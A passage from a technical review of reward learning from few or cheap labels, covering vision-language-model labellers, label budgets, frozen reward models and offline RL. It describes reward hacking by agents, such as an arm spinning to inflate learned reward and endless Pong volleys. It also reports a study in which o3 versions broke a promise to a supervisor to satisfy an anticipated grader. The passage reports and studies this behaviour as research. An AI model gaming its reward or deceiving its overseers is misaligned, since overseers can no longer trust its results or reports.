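These models date from 2024 and 2025, and most are small, so current ones should do better, but the pattern of mistakes may persist. Wang and colleagues found that errors became rarer as the two images differed more in progress towards the goal. *PRIMT* found a similar pattern when it compared a model's labels with those of human experts. The labels are therefore more useful early in training, when clips differ widely, than near the end, when they have to distinguish between two good attempts.

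If the mistakes were random, an agent could make up for them with more labels. By the earlier calculation, a teacher who is right 80% of the time has to give at least 3.6 answers to replace one reliable answer, which is practical when the teacher is a machine. But a model that misreads a certain kind of image will probably misread it again, so more labels would only repeat the mistake. Kong and Yang's theorem does not cover such a teacher.

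Better use of the same answers can also help. Chen and colleagues trained a second reward model to predict whether the current image shows progress over one from a few steps earlier. It gives a reward of 1 or −1 only if its confidence is high and its prediction is the same with the images in either order. In the four Minecraft tasks, adding this reward raised average success from 45% with RL-VLM-F to 76%, above the 66% for a dense hand-written reward. Each figure comes from only three training runs per task, evaluated at their best point.

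A model trained to judge attempts at a task can also do so better than a general one. *Robometer* (2026) presents a reward model for robots that compares whole videos. On pairs of attempts of different quality, its accuracy was 27% higher than that of GPT-5 mini, which was given only the final frames.

### A cheap opinion and an expensive one

RL-VLM-F replaces human judgment entirely, so nothing corrects the vision-language model's errors about the task. In the 2016 proposal, people still made occasional judgments, and the proxy signal served only as evidence about them. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) introduces ROVED, a method closer to that design.

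The cheap signal is a small network that measures how well an image matches a sentence such as "open the door". The program adds up these scores over each of two clips and labels the clip with the higher total as better. It keeps the label if the current reward model roughly agrees, and reverses it if the reward model gives it a probability below one in a thousand. It sends the cases in between to the expensive teacher, up to 32 from each batch of 128. The teacher's answers train the reward model and also correct the cheap network.

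On most of eight robot-arm tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many labels from an "oracle", which may be a person or a large model. It needed 64% fewer for pressing a button, 67% fewer for sweeping a block into a hole and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. When its lightweight network had already learned a related task, 2,500 oracle labels were as effective as 25,000. Ghosh and colleagues did not measure how long people take to provide these labels, but thousands are still a lot to ask of one user.

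With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the slower teacher, ROVED needed 10,000 queries, while RL-VLM-F used 20,000. At about five seconds per query, that takes about 14 hours for ROVED and 28 for RL-VLM-F. The small network takes less than a hundredth of a second per label.

The ablations support treating a cheap signal as evidence. The cheap network alone failed on these tasks. When the teacher did not correct it, success rose and then fell. Sending the teacher random pairs instead of doubtful ones also did worse, so selecting pairs helped here, perhaps because a second opinion identifies doubtful pairs better than a reward model's own uncertainty does.

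*Preference VLM*, an earlier version of the method, tested training without any human labels. The program filtered the vision-language model's labels in the same way, but the agent still made little progress. A reward model trained on bad labels can't reliably identify which labels are bad, so the filter made its errors worse.

Another defence against noisy labels is to change the loss. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes mean absolute error as better suited to such labels than cross-entropy. If a model is 99% sure of one answer and the label says the opposite, the cross-entropy is 4.6, nearly seven times its value for an undecided model. The absolute error is 0.99, only about twice its value for an undecided model. Wrong labels are therefore less able to overturn what the model has learned, but correct labels are also less able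 to fix its mistakes.

### How to divide a budget

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how much of a fixed budget should go to cheap labels. They take their definition of scalable oversight from the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. Their tasks were yes-or-no questions about text. A small language model supplied weak labels at an assumed price of $0.10 each, and correct labels cost $1 each. They trained a larger model first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones.

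The table gives the best result for each budget, averaged over three datasets. The last column follows from the prices.

| Budget | Accuracy | Weak share of labels | Weak share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

Ten weak labels help more than one correct label when the budget is very small, but weak labels only lower accuracy when the budget is large. In between, a mixture works best, because the model soon learns all it can from weak labels, and each further dollar then helps more when spent on correct ones. At $257, the best mixture has roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones. Requesting correct labels where the model was least certain raised accuracy at that budget from 77% to 79%, which is within the margin of error.

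The range of budgets over which weak labels help depends on the model being trained. A larger model needed fewer correct labels, and GPT-4o mini reached 92% on one set of questions with only ten examples, so weak labels added nothing. Such a model can already answer most of the questions and needs examples only to identify the task. A robot's reward model usually starts without such knowledge, so cheap labels should be useful over a wider range of budgets. However, errors in those labels could do more harm than they do in a text classifier, because an agent that maximises a learned reward may seek out the inputs on which the labels are wrong.

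Later work on language models has found that labels that take little human effort sometimes bring large gains and sometimes none. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a small classifier on 500 original labels from a dataset of comparisons and used its predictions as training labels. Models trained on these predictions did better than models trained directly on original labels until the latter had between 1,000 and 2,500 of them, two to five times as many as the classifier used.

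*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small starting set barely improved a reward model, while adding comparisons that people and models had checked improved it steadily. Its annotators spent ten seconds to five minutes on each pair, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) also treats the effort spent on each label as a choice. The preferred item in each comparison is the best of N candidates, and a larger N makes the comparison more informative but takes more work to produce. The paper recommends a large N when people do the labelling and labels are few, and a small N with more comparisons when a model can label easily.

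## How agents exploit a reward model that is no longer updated

An agent often keeps training after the feedback budget runs out. Its reward model is then frozen, meaning that it gets no more labels, whereas an online reward model keeps receiving labels on the agent's current behaviour. Any reward model makes mistakes, and an agent that trains against the same mistakes for long enough tends to find them. This leads to reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, in which the agent's behaviour scores highly on the reward it is optimising but does badly at the intended task.

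### Why optimisation finds the errors

A reward model is accurate only for behaviour similar to the clips it has trained on. For other behaviour, its predictions are guesses, some too high and some too low. If an agent behaved at random, these errors would roughly cancel out. But training reinforces the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, so it favours behaviour whose predicted reward is too high.

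Suppose an agent has learned a way of walking with a true reward of 2, which the reward model predicts correctly. It also tries unfamiliar movements, all with a true reward of 0. The model's predictions for these movements have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent switches if the model predicts a reward above 2 for any of them. The table gives average values.

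| Unfamiliar movements tried | Highest prediction among them | Agent's choice | Its predicted reward | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | Walking | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | New movement | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | New movement | 3.2 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | New movement | 4.9 | 0 |

As the agent trains, its predicted reward keeps rising while its true reward falls to zero. Averaging the predictions of five networks with independent errors would cut the standard deviation of the error to 0.45. The best of 1,000 new movements would then have a predicted reward of about 1.4, so the agent would keep walking.

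Averaging does not help when all the networks make the same mistake. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. In most of the recorded attempts, the spoon approached from in front of the face. From there, moving the spoon forwards also moves it closer to the mouth, and the reward model learned to reward moving forwards.

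In a simplified version, suppose the true reward is minus the spoon's distance from the mouth in centimetres. Ten centimetres in front of the mouth, the true and learned rewards are both −10, and at the mouth both are 0. Ten centimetres past the mouth, the true reward is −10 again but the learned reward is +10. This model would rank any two spoon positions in front of the face correctly, but it would also reward the robot for moving the spoon behind the patient's head. Causal confusion means relying on a feature that merely accompanies what matters. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion" when it happens in a reward model.

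### Labels from the start of training only

Christiano and colleagues saw the problem in a 2017 ablation in which the scripted teacher gave all its answers at the beginning of training instead of spreading them out. They report that this can lead to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long volleys.

The early clips probably explain this. A Pong agent that moves at random loses almost every point, so its clips contain many missed balls and hardly any winning shots. A reward model can learn from these clips that a miss is bad, but they contain little evidence that scoring is better than keeping the ball in play, so an agent can earn the highest predicted reward by volleying endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training.

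In the 2016 proposal, Amodei and colleagues list training a reward function in advance and then fixing it as a possible defence for cases in which an agent can influence its own feedback, because the agent cannot change such a function. They add that fixing it prevents later improvements, which may create other vulnerabilities.

### A finished reward model and a new agent

The Pong reward model had been trained only on beginners' play. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues ran a more demanding test, using reward models trained on labels collected throughout a successful run. For each of their nine Atari games, they took the reward model from the best run with 6,800 comparisons, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

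The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had learned alongside their reward models, even though having a complete reward model from the first step should have made its task easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Ibarz and colleagues show one run for each of these three games, and in each run the predicted reward rose sharply as the game score collapsed.

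They trace some of these loopholes to timing. The learned rewards usually added up to roughly the right total over 1,000 steps, but the totals were less accurate over 25 steps, a natural result of labelling whole clips. If a reward model gives part of the credit for picking up a key while the character is still walking towards it, an agent could walk back and forth near the key and collect that credit repeatedly without ever picking it up.

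The new agent also had far more time to search for such tricks. Its frozen reward model stayed fixed for 50 million steps, 500 times as long as the 100,000 steps between label updates in the original runs. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. With online labels, the game score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when the teacher made mistakes, but the drops were temporary.

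### A better first agent can leave a worse reward model

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found a case in which an agent performed well but its reward model was poor. They trained a simulated cheetah to run, using 2,000 scripted comparisons of 50-step clips and a method close to PEBBLE but without its exploration stage. They then froze the reward model and trained new agents on it. A relearning failure occurs when the first agent does well but the new ones do badly.

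The experiment varied how much the first agent practised, from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. Each setting had ten runs with five new agents per run. More practice made the first agent better, as expected, but made the new agents worse.

The likely reason is the mix of clips the teacher compared. The comparisons came in 50 equal batches, so the first agent practised for 20,000 steps between batches in the shortest runs and 160,000 in the longest. With 160,000 steps, the agent soon ran well and most clips showed good running, while with 20,000 the clips ranged from poor to good. A new agent begins by flailing, so it needs a reward model that can tell flailing from the beginnings of a stride. A model trained mostly on comparisons between good running and slightly better running gives it little guidance at that stage. McKinney and colleagues present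 this as a hypothesis, and they saw no such effect in a small grid world.

This complicates the advice of Hu and colleagues to ask about the agent's current behaviour. Such questions can help the current agent but leave gaps in the reward model for the next one. That may not matter if the reward model is only used to train one agent. McKinney and colleagues argue, though, that the method has then learned a policy, with the reward function as an aid, and has not really learned a reward function. Most of the label savings in PEBBLE, SURF and their successors come from experiments that evaluated only the first agent, so they don't show that those reward models could be reused with a stronger learning algorithm or a different robot.

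A second grid world shows the role of random errors more directly. It has two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The first agents mostly stayed there, so there were few clips of the outer room, and a single network sometimes predicted high rewards there for no reason. McKinney and colleagues call these predictions "reward delusions", a term that Xu and Denil, in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, also use for errors that robots learn to exploit.

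With a single network, some new agents did much better than the first ones, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With an average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its predecessor. Averaging hardly changed the first agents' performance, so evaluating only those agents would have missed the benefit. The running experiments used a single network, and it is unclear whether averaging would have helped there.

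Language models show signs of a similar problem. McKinney and colleagues cite Yuntao Bai and colleagues, who found that a reward model was worse at predicting which of two texts people preferred when it gave both high scores. Training steers a language model towards high-scoring texts.

### Whether more labels cure causal confusion

The feeding robot comes from the most systematic study of frozen reward models, by Tien and colleagues. They started with a policy trained on the true reward and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, so that they could record both good and bad attempts. A scripted teacher then compared every pair of attempts, which gave 780 comparisons for 40 attempts, 7,140 for 120 and 52,326 for 324. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained a new agent on it for a million steps.

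The table covers three tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a patient, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. Accuracy is the share of comparisons between unseen recordings that the reward model predicted correctly. The results are averages over three runs.

| Task | Comparisons | Accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
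| Reaching | 780 | 94% | 4% | 83% |
| Reaching | 7,140 | 96% | 5% | 83% |
| Reaching | 52,326 | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89% | 6% | 99% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96% | 44% | 99% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 780 | 87% | 0% | 97% |
| Scratching | 7,140 | 92% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Scratching | 52,326 | 93% | 1.3% | 97% |

More labels helped a good deal in feeding and very little in the other two tasks. Even in feeding, the agent trained with 52,326 comparisons had a true reward of −27, against 129 for the agent trained on the true reward. Tien and colleagues also confirmed that the new agents had learned to optimize the reward they were given. In all nine cases, the new agent scored higher on the learned reward than the agent trained on the true reward did, for instance 277 against 124 in feeding.

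In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward in the recordings, and the reward model learned this correlation. At ordinary speeds it made almost no difference, and the model correctly rated a folded arm below one that reached the target. But the trained arm spun faster than any arm in the recordings, and the tiny error, multiplied by such an extreme speed, outweighed everything else in the predicted reward.

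A reward model's high accuracy therefore did not guarantee a good agent. When the teacher sometimes answered wrongly, agents trained on some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons performed worse than agents trained on others with 98.5%. Adding comparisons from this teacher even seemed to lower performance, although the share of wrong answers stayed just under 3%.

A larger network didn't reliably help either. Tien and colleagues compared two network sizes using EPIC, a measure of the difference between two reward functions that is 0 when they are equivalent. The larger network was slightly closer to the true reward on the recorded behaviour (0.21 against 0.23), but further from it on the behaviour of the agents trained with these networks (0.71 against 0.60).

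The reward model's inputs mattered more than its size. Removing joint angles, rotation speeds and other irrelevant inputs greatly improved reaching. It didn't help in feeding, where the main error involved the spoon's position, which the reward model needed. In another version of the feeding task, the agent succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's inputs included information about the food and 4% when they didn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. The policy didn't need the information, since an agent without it succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward.

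In the scratching task, the reward model's inputs contained enough information to determine whether the robot was scratching, but the model failed to combine them. Adding one input that indicated a successful scratch dramatically improved the agent's performance. This is useful where engineers can build such a detector, although a reliable success detector already provides much of the information that a reward function would.

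The cheetah was the exception. With 780 comparisons, its reward model overrated the new agent, but with 52,326 it correctly rated the expert far higher. The new agent still ran poorly, but this time the reward model was sound and the agent failed to optimise it. Tien and colleagues think the reward model was good because the task is simple, with performance depending almost entirely on forward speed. Their recordings also ranged from random to expert movement, a range that McKinney and colleagues think was missing from their own longest runs.

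Confusion also occurs in reward models that are not trained on comparisons. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained reward models directly on the true reward of each step, using an expert's behaviour in simple grid worlds. One model matched the true reward closely on that behaviour but had learned a different rule. In a slightly different world, an agent following that rule would have gone to an object that destroys the goal and received a true return of zero.

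### How new labels close a loophole

Online labels work because the agent's exploits appear in the clips the teacher judges. If an agent starts spinning its arm, the teacher marks clips of spinning as worse, the predicted reward for spinning falls, and the agent stops spinning. Ibarz and colleagues compare the process to adversarial training, in which a network trains on inputs chosen to fool it. The agent searches for the reward model's errors, and each one it finds can become a training example.

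This requires the teacher to see the exploit. Towards the end of a full Atari run, Ibarz and colleagues scheduled about five comparisons per 100,000 steps, or ten clips drawn at random. The next table shows how long an exploit would take, on average, to appear in one of these clips.

| Share of clips that show the exploit | Chance that one of ten clips shows it | Average practice before the teacher sees it |
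|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 100,000 steps |
| 10% | 65% | 150,000 steps |
| 1% | 10% | 1 million steps |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10 million steps |

The teacher quickly sees an exploit that takes up much of the agent's time, but may miss a rare one. In a game, a rare exploit usually loses few points, so missing it does little harm. But a robot that knocks someone over in only one clip out of a thousand can seriously hurt them. Human teachers also added delay, since their answers arrived about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps.

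To correct an exploit, the labeller must also see it paired with better behaviour. If both clips in a pair show a spinning arm, the labeller's answer provides no evidence that reaching is preferable. When half of an agent's clips show the exploit, half of all random pairs will contrast it with other behaviour, but when 95% of clips show it, fewer than one pair in ten will. Correction is therefore easiest while the exploit is still spreading. Drawing some clips from older experience, as PEBBLE does, keeps examples of other behaviour available.

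Even when the teacher corrects an exploit, one answer may change little. The 2017 and 2018 reward models assume that 10% of answers are random, so they treat a surprising correction as a likely mistake. If the model puts the exploit ahead by 5 in predicted total reward and the teacher disagrees, that answer has about a ninth of the effect on predicted rewards that it would have without this assumption. With a lead of 8, it has less than a hundredth. Exploits with a very high predicted reward are therefore the slowest to correct, and they are also the ones the agent's training favors most.

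Tien and colleagues found that online labels did not always work. They took agents already trained on a confused reward model. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded ten new attempts, compared them with one another and with the original recordings, and trained the reward model and agent a little further. The agents still performed poorly, even though the reward model continued to predict comparisons accurately. The test was preliminary and didn't show why the new labels failed to help. Unlike in the Atari experiments, the agents had finished learning the wrong behaviour before the first correction.

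They also tried to prevent exploitation without new labels by penalising an agent for behaviour unlike the recordings. They calculated the penalty with a second network, trained in advance to recognise unfamiliar behaviour. This made matters worse, apparently because the agent found errors in the second network too. Research on learning from fixed recordings has developed more careful forms of this pessimism.

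### Exploits that pass inspection

Some exploits persist because the teacher approves of them. For example, the robot hand only appeared to grasp an object, and more answers from the same camera position would have strengthened the mistake. People can also introduce loopholes by rewarding what looks like progress.

Scripted teachers can also reinforce flawed behavior, because their preferences are computed from the benchmark's hand-written reward. When Lee and colleagues trained the two-legged walker on that reward, it achieved the maximum score while walking on one leg. The walker that people taught with PEBBLE used both legs and moved more naturally.

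The case is a useful reminder that hand-written rewards can be exploited too. It is weaker evidence that learned rewards resist exploitation, since the exploited reward was the benchmark's and nobody tested the learned one by freezing it and training a new agent on it. The usual experiments would also have missed the problem, because a scripted teacher that uses the benchmark reward would not have marked down the one-legged walk, and the evaluation would have recorded it as a complete success.

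### When the agent can anticipate the grader

The 2016 proposal was made in the hope that an agent would not manipulate an easily obtained signal if its real reward came from an occasional careful evaluation. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, provide evidence for and against this. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 language model from a training run without safety training, and trained copies further on invented documents about what an automatic grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the two were reversed.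 For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In tests of coding style, the late version also tended to favor what the grader rewarded more than the early one did, but the increase was clear in only some of them. The 9% fits the 2016 reasoning, since a model that follows its grader behaves well if the grader rewards honesty, but the 87% shows that such a model can also act against what it has learned its developers want if the grader rewards something else. The experiment tests only an assumption behind the proposal, because it did not involve rare labels or a careful evaluation that could overrule an easily obtained one.

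## Learning from fixed recordings with few labels

Robotics laboratories and hospitals often hold large records of past behaviour, and practising in the real world can be expensive or dangerous. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of such recordings. When labels are scarce, a teacher usually judges a small part of the recordings, and a reward model trained on those judgments fills in the rewards for the rest. A learning algorithm then uses the recordings and their rewards to train a policy.

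The reward model usually stays frozen once the policy starts training. Unlike the live agents that learned to exploit frozen reward models, an offline agent cannot try out a trick and practise it. If nobody recorded an arm spinning very fast, no step in the data carries the inflated reward for spinning. But if the agent wrongly estimates that an unrecorded action leads to a good result, it cannot correct the mistake by trying the action, and the teacher never sees a clip of it.

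### Treating unlabelled steps as failures

*Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) is an early study of this setting. Its experiments used a simulated robot arm with two cameras and four tasks, such as putting an object into a box and stacking a banana. Each task had about 8,000 recorded episodes, and the true reward was 1 when the task was solved and 0 otherwise.

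In one experiment, the reward model saw the true reward at every step of just 16 to 47 successful episodes per task, or 0.2 to 0.6% of the recordings. This is unusually close to the 2016 proposal, although the labelled episodes were all successes and not a random sample. The model's output R(s) estimates the probability that the task is solved in state s. For a labelled step with reward r, the loss is

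−[r ln R(s) + (1 − r) ln(1 − R(s))],

and for an unlabelled step it is −ln(1 − R(s)), as if the reward were known to be zero.

Some unlabelled episodes also succeed, so some of these zeros are wrong. These errors do limited harm because the loss averages the labelled and unlabelled steps separately and weights the two averages equally. Suppose views of a finished task make up 5% of the labelled steps and 1% of the unlabelled ones. The loss for these views is lowest when R = 5/(5 + 1) = 0.83. For views that appear only before the task is finished, the loss is lowest when R = 0, so success still scores much higher than failure.

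When the reward model was trained only on the labelled episodes, the resulting agents sometimes did worse than behavioural cloning, which imitates successful recordings. Adding the unlabelled steps to the training data as zeros brought the agents close to those trained on the true reward. Labelling up to eight times as many episodes improved the labels-only model, but it seldom matched the model that also used unlabelled steps, which did about equally well with any of these amounts. Both models had the same labels, so this is good evidence that unlabelled data brings real gains, the second of the 2016 tests.

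The label count excludes the episodes used to choose between reward models trained with different settings. Konyushkova and colleagues labelled another 59 to 101 episodes per task for this, more than they used for training. With these included, labels covered 1.2 to 1.5% of the recordings.

They also tried a coarser label, which marks an episode as successful but not when it succeeded. With 181 to 371 such episodes per task, their method first assumes that the reward switches from 0 to 1 at the same time step in every successful episode. It then splits the recordings into two halves, trains a reward model on each and uses each model to relabel the other half, several times over. Neither model trains on labels it produced, which reduces the risk that a mistake reinforces itself. This method was among the best on all four tasks. They conclude that step-by-step labels are unnecessary with 200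 to 300 successful episodes, but can help with only 20 to 50.

### Zeros without a reward model

A simpler approach uses no reward model. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave every unlabelled step a reward of zero, the lowest possible, and trained the policy directly on the resulting data.

Giving unlabelled steps a reward of zero can be reasonable when the labelled steps are chosen at random. If 1% of steps have labels, the average reward of every action shrinks to about 1% of its true value. Two actions worth 10 and 5 then appear to be worth 0.1 and 0.05, so the better one still looks better. The unlabelled steps also show the agent what its actions lead to.

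Giving unlabelled steps a reward of zero is riskier when the labelled recordings are not a random sample. If a robot has labelled recordings of clumsy attempts to cut an onion and unlabelled recordings of skilful ones, zeros would make skilful cutting look worthless. Yu and colleagues prove a bound that captures the trade-off between this bias and the benefit of more data. The bias grows in proportion to H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks, while the error from having too little data grows with H². Zeros therefore help most on long tasks with few labelled recordings and many unlabelled ones. Giving more weight to unlabelled steps with high estimated value reduces the bias. Yu and colleagues found that zeros could outperform learned reward models in simulated locomotion, navigation and manipulation.

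### Pessimism

How well an agent copes with wrong rewards depends on its learning algorithm. Konyushkova and colleagues tested two algorithms with the same learned reward. D4PG, which looks for the action with the highest estimated value even if it isn't in the recordings, failed completely, although it had learned something on every task from the true reward. CRR, which they used in their main experiments, did nearly as well as with the true reward. It imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those with higher estimated value, so a wrong reward can change which recorded actions it favours but is unlikely to lead it to new ones.

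CRR's caution is a form of pessimism, which means discounting the value of behaviour with little data. Another form subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from an action's estimated value, where n is the number of times the action appears in the recordings of that state. If the penalty is 3/√n, an action with an estimated value of 5 and 100 recordings drops to 4.7, while one with an estimated value of 7 and a single recording drops to 4, so the agent chooses the first. Optimistic exploration instead favours actions with little data, which makes sense only if the agent can try them and observe the results.

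Pessimism limits exploitation of the reward model's errors because the largest overestimates tend to concern unfamiliar behaviour, where the penalty is also largest. Tien and colleagues' live agents apparently exploited a similar penalty, but an offline agent cannot search for the penalty's errors by acting. Pessimism does not protect against errors about familiar behaviour. If hundreds of recordings show a robot hand that only appears to grasp an object, and the reward model scores them highly, the penalty will be small and the agent will copy the behaviour.

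### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can work so well that the rewards hardly matter. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on D4RL, a popular collection of recordings. On recordings of a moderately skilled one-legged hopper, a standard algorithm scored 1,152 when trained with the true rewards, 1,193 with every reward replaced by the average, and 964 with every reward set to zero. A random policy scored 18. An earlier version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), had already reported the problem.

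Li, Misra and colleagues went further in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), training agents on random rewards and on the true reward with its sign reversed. The table gives the hopper's scores with ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. The researchers had removed the final step of each fall from the recordings that all the ATAC agents trained on.

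| Recorded behaviour | Its own score | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 1 | 4 | 19 | 23 | 18 | 31 |
| Medium skill | 44 | 53 | 88 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Mixed, from many policies | 15 | 27 | 99 | 66 | 77 | 48 |

The explanation is that recording stops when the hopper falls, so the data contain nothing after a fall, and a pessimistic agent avoids whatever leads to one. If the reward is −1 at every step, an early fall should be attractive. With γ = 0.99, staying upright forever is worth −100, but if the algorithm assumes that leaving the recorded data is worth −200, the agent still prefers to stay upright. In the recordings of random movement, the hopper fell after 22 steps on average, but the agent trained on reversed rewards stayed up for 959 of a possible 1,000. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct.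 On the medium-skill recordings, the longest runs also had the highest scores, so the task was almost entirely to stay upright.

The effect weakens when the recordings contain many ways to survive, as in the mixed set. It largely disappears for the cheetah, whose recordings all last 1,000 steps however badly it runs. With wrong rewards, the cheetah usually did no better than the behaviour in its recordings.

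The scores also somewhat overstate what an agent can do without a correct reward. For each set of recordings and each kind of reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four degrees of pessimism and kept the one that did best on the real task, which a user with only wrong rewards could not do.

Pessimistic algorithms tend to keep an agent close to the behaviour in its recordings, which can be useful in itself. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from the recordings of 16 simulated navigation tasks and trained two ordinary pessimistic algorithms on what remained. One stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks and the other on six. But if the recordings mostly show behaviour that the user doesn't want, even the correct reward may not lead to the right policy.

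An agent that matches true-reward performance on the medium-skill hopper after ten comparisons may have learned nothing from those comparisons. A useful test therefore needs a control that trains the same algorithm on the same recordings with wrong rewards. Konyushkova and colleagues' result is fairly safe from this objection because agents with a worse reward model did much worse on the same recordings.

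### Asking about recordings

Shin and colleagues found only five of 17 datasets suitable for testing reward learning. In one of them, recorded in a maze, the score fell from 135 with the true reward to 35 or less with zero or constant rewards. They then trained reward models on scripted comparisons of recorded clips. In two mazes, with 10 to 15 comparisons chosen by disagreement between reward models, agents reached 94% and 86% of true-reward performance, on a scale where a random policy scores 0%. With randomly chosen comparisons, they reached 78% and 72%. Shin and colleagues conclude that choosing by disagreement beat random choice on all five datasets, but in their own results it scored lower on one, a traffic simulation, with 89 against 110. Each score is an average of only three runs.

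The agents could also combine pieces of recordings into behaviour that no single recording showed. An agent trained on 1,000 recordings of random actions learned to balance a pole on a cart for an average of 111 steps out of 200, compared with 23 in the recordings. Another agent learned to circle a maze anticlockwise, although no recording contained a full circuit.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, aim for good results from just ten comparisons. Their method trains two reward models and uses each to estimate the value of recorded clips, including the rewards that should follow. It then asks about the pair of clips A and B with the largest

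|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|,

where V₁ and V₂ are the two value estimates. If the first model values A at 10 and B at 3, and the second values them at 4 and 5, the result is 8, and the models disagree about which clip is better. If they value another clip, C, at 9 and 3, the result for A and C is 0, because both prefer A by the same margin. Using long-term value makes the question more relevant to the choice of policy than disagreement about the reward within a clip.

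OPRIDE also guards against overoptimisation. On the 30% of steps where its value estimates vary most, it lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7. A next state with an estimated value of 50 then contributes 35 instead of 49.5. The lower discount factor is pessimistic only when values are positive, as they are here because the paper assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

The main experiments used Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, with 1,000 recordings per task. Only 50 came from a competent but noisy policy, and the other 950 came from a version of it that often acted at random. Over all 24 tasks, OPRIDE averaged 61, compared with 53 for IDRL, which also looks for questions relevant to the choice of policy, and 33 for Shin and colleagues' method. In mazes with a four-legged robot, the gap between OPRIDE and IDRL was smaller, with average scores of 57 and 53.

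Yang and colleagues ran the wrong-reward control on seven of the robot-arm tasks. The last two columns show results with ten scripted comparisons.

| Task | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward | Shin and colleagues' method | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a coffee cup | 8 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 59 |
| Disassembling | 9 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 27 |
| Hammering | 38 | 46 | 23 | 16 | 50 |
| Pushing | 58 | 34 | 5 | 11 | 59 |
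| Pushing past a wall | 82 | 80 | 18 | 7 | 102 |
| Soccer | 33 | 41 | 44 | 34 | 45 |
| Sweeping | 29 | 29 | 25 | 7 | 79 |

OPRIDE's labels clearly mattered on the coffee cup and sweeping tasks, but on three tasks OPRIDE beat the best wrong reward by less than five points. The older method did worse than training with zero rewards on six of the seven tasks, so a reward learned from so few answers can evidently be worse than no reward.

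The ablations support both parts of OPRIDE. Across another set of seven tasks, Preference Transformer, the method OPRIDE builds on, averaged 46. Lowering the discount factor and asking random questions raised the average to 58. Then choosing the questions by disagreement instead gave 57, and choosing them by value gave 83. This is among the clearest gains from choosing questions in the literature, perhaps because there were only ten questions, so a wasted one used up a tenth of them. More comparisons still helped, raising the score on the pushing task from 51 with ten to 77 with 20 and 84 with 100. The main results don't include an agent trained on the same recordings with the true reward, so they don't show how close OPRIDE comes to matching one.

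### Learning about the world before the task

The second 2026 method postpones the labels even further. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, the agent first learns from unlabelled recordings which states each action tends to lead to, and only then which of those states the teacher wants. If M(s, a, s′) is the expected number of future visits to state s′ after action a in state s, with later visits counting for less, the value of the action is

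Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′),

summed over all states s′. Suppose one action leads to 5 such visits to the kitchen and 1 to the hall, and another leads to 2 and 4. If only the kitchen earns a reward of 1, the actions are worth 5 and 2. If only the hall does, they are worth 1 and 4. Learning the visits requires no labels, and the same visits serve for both rewards.

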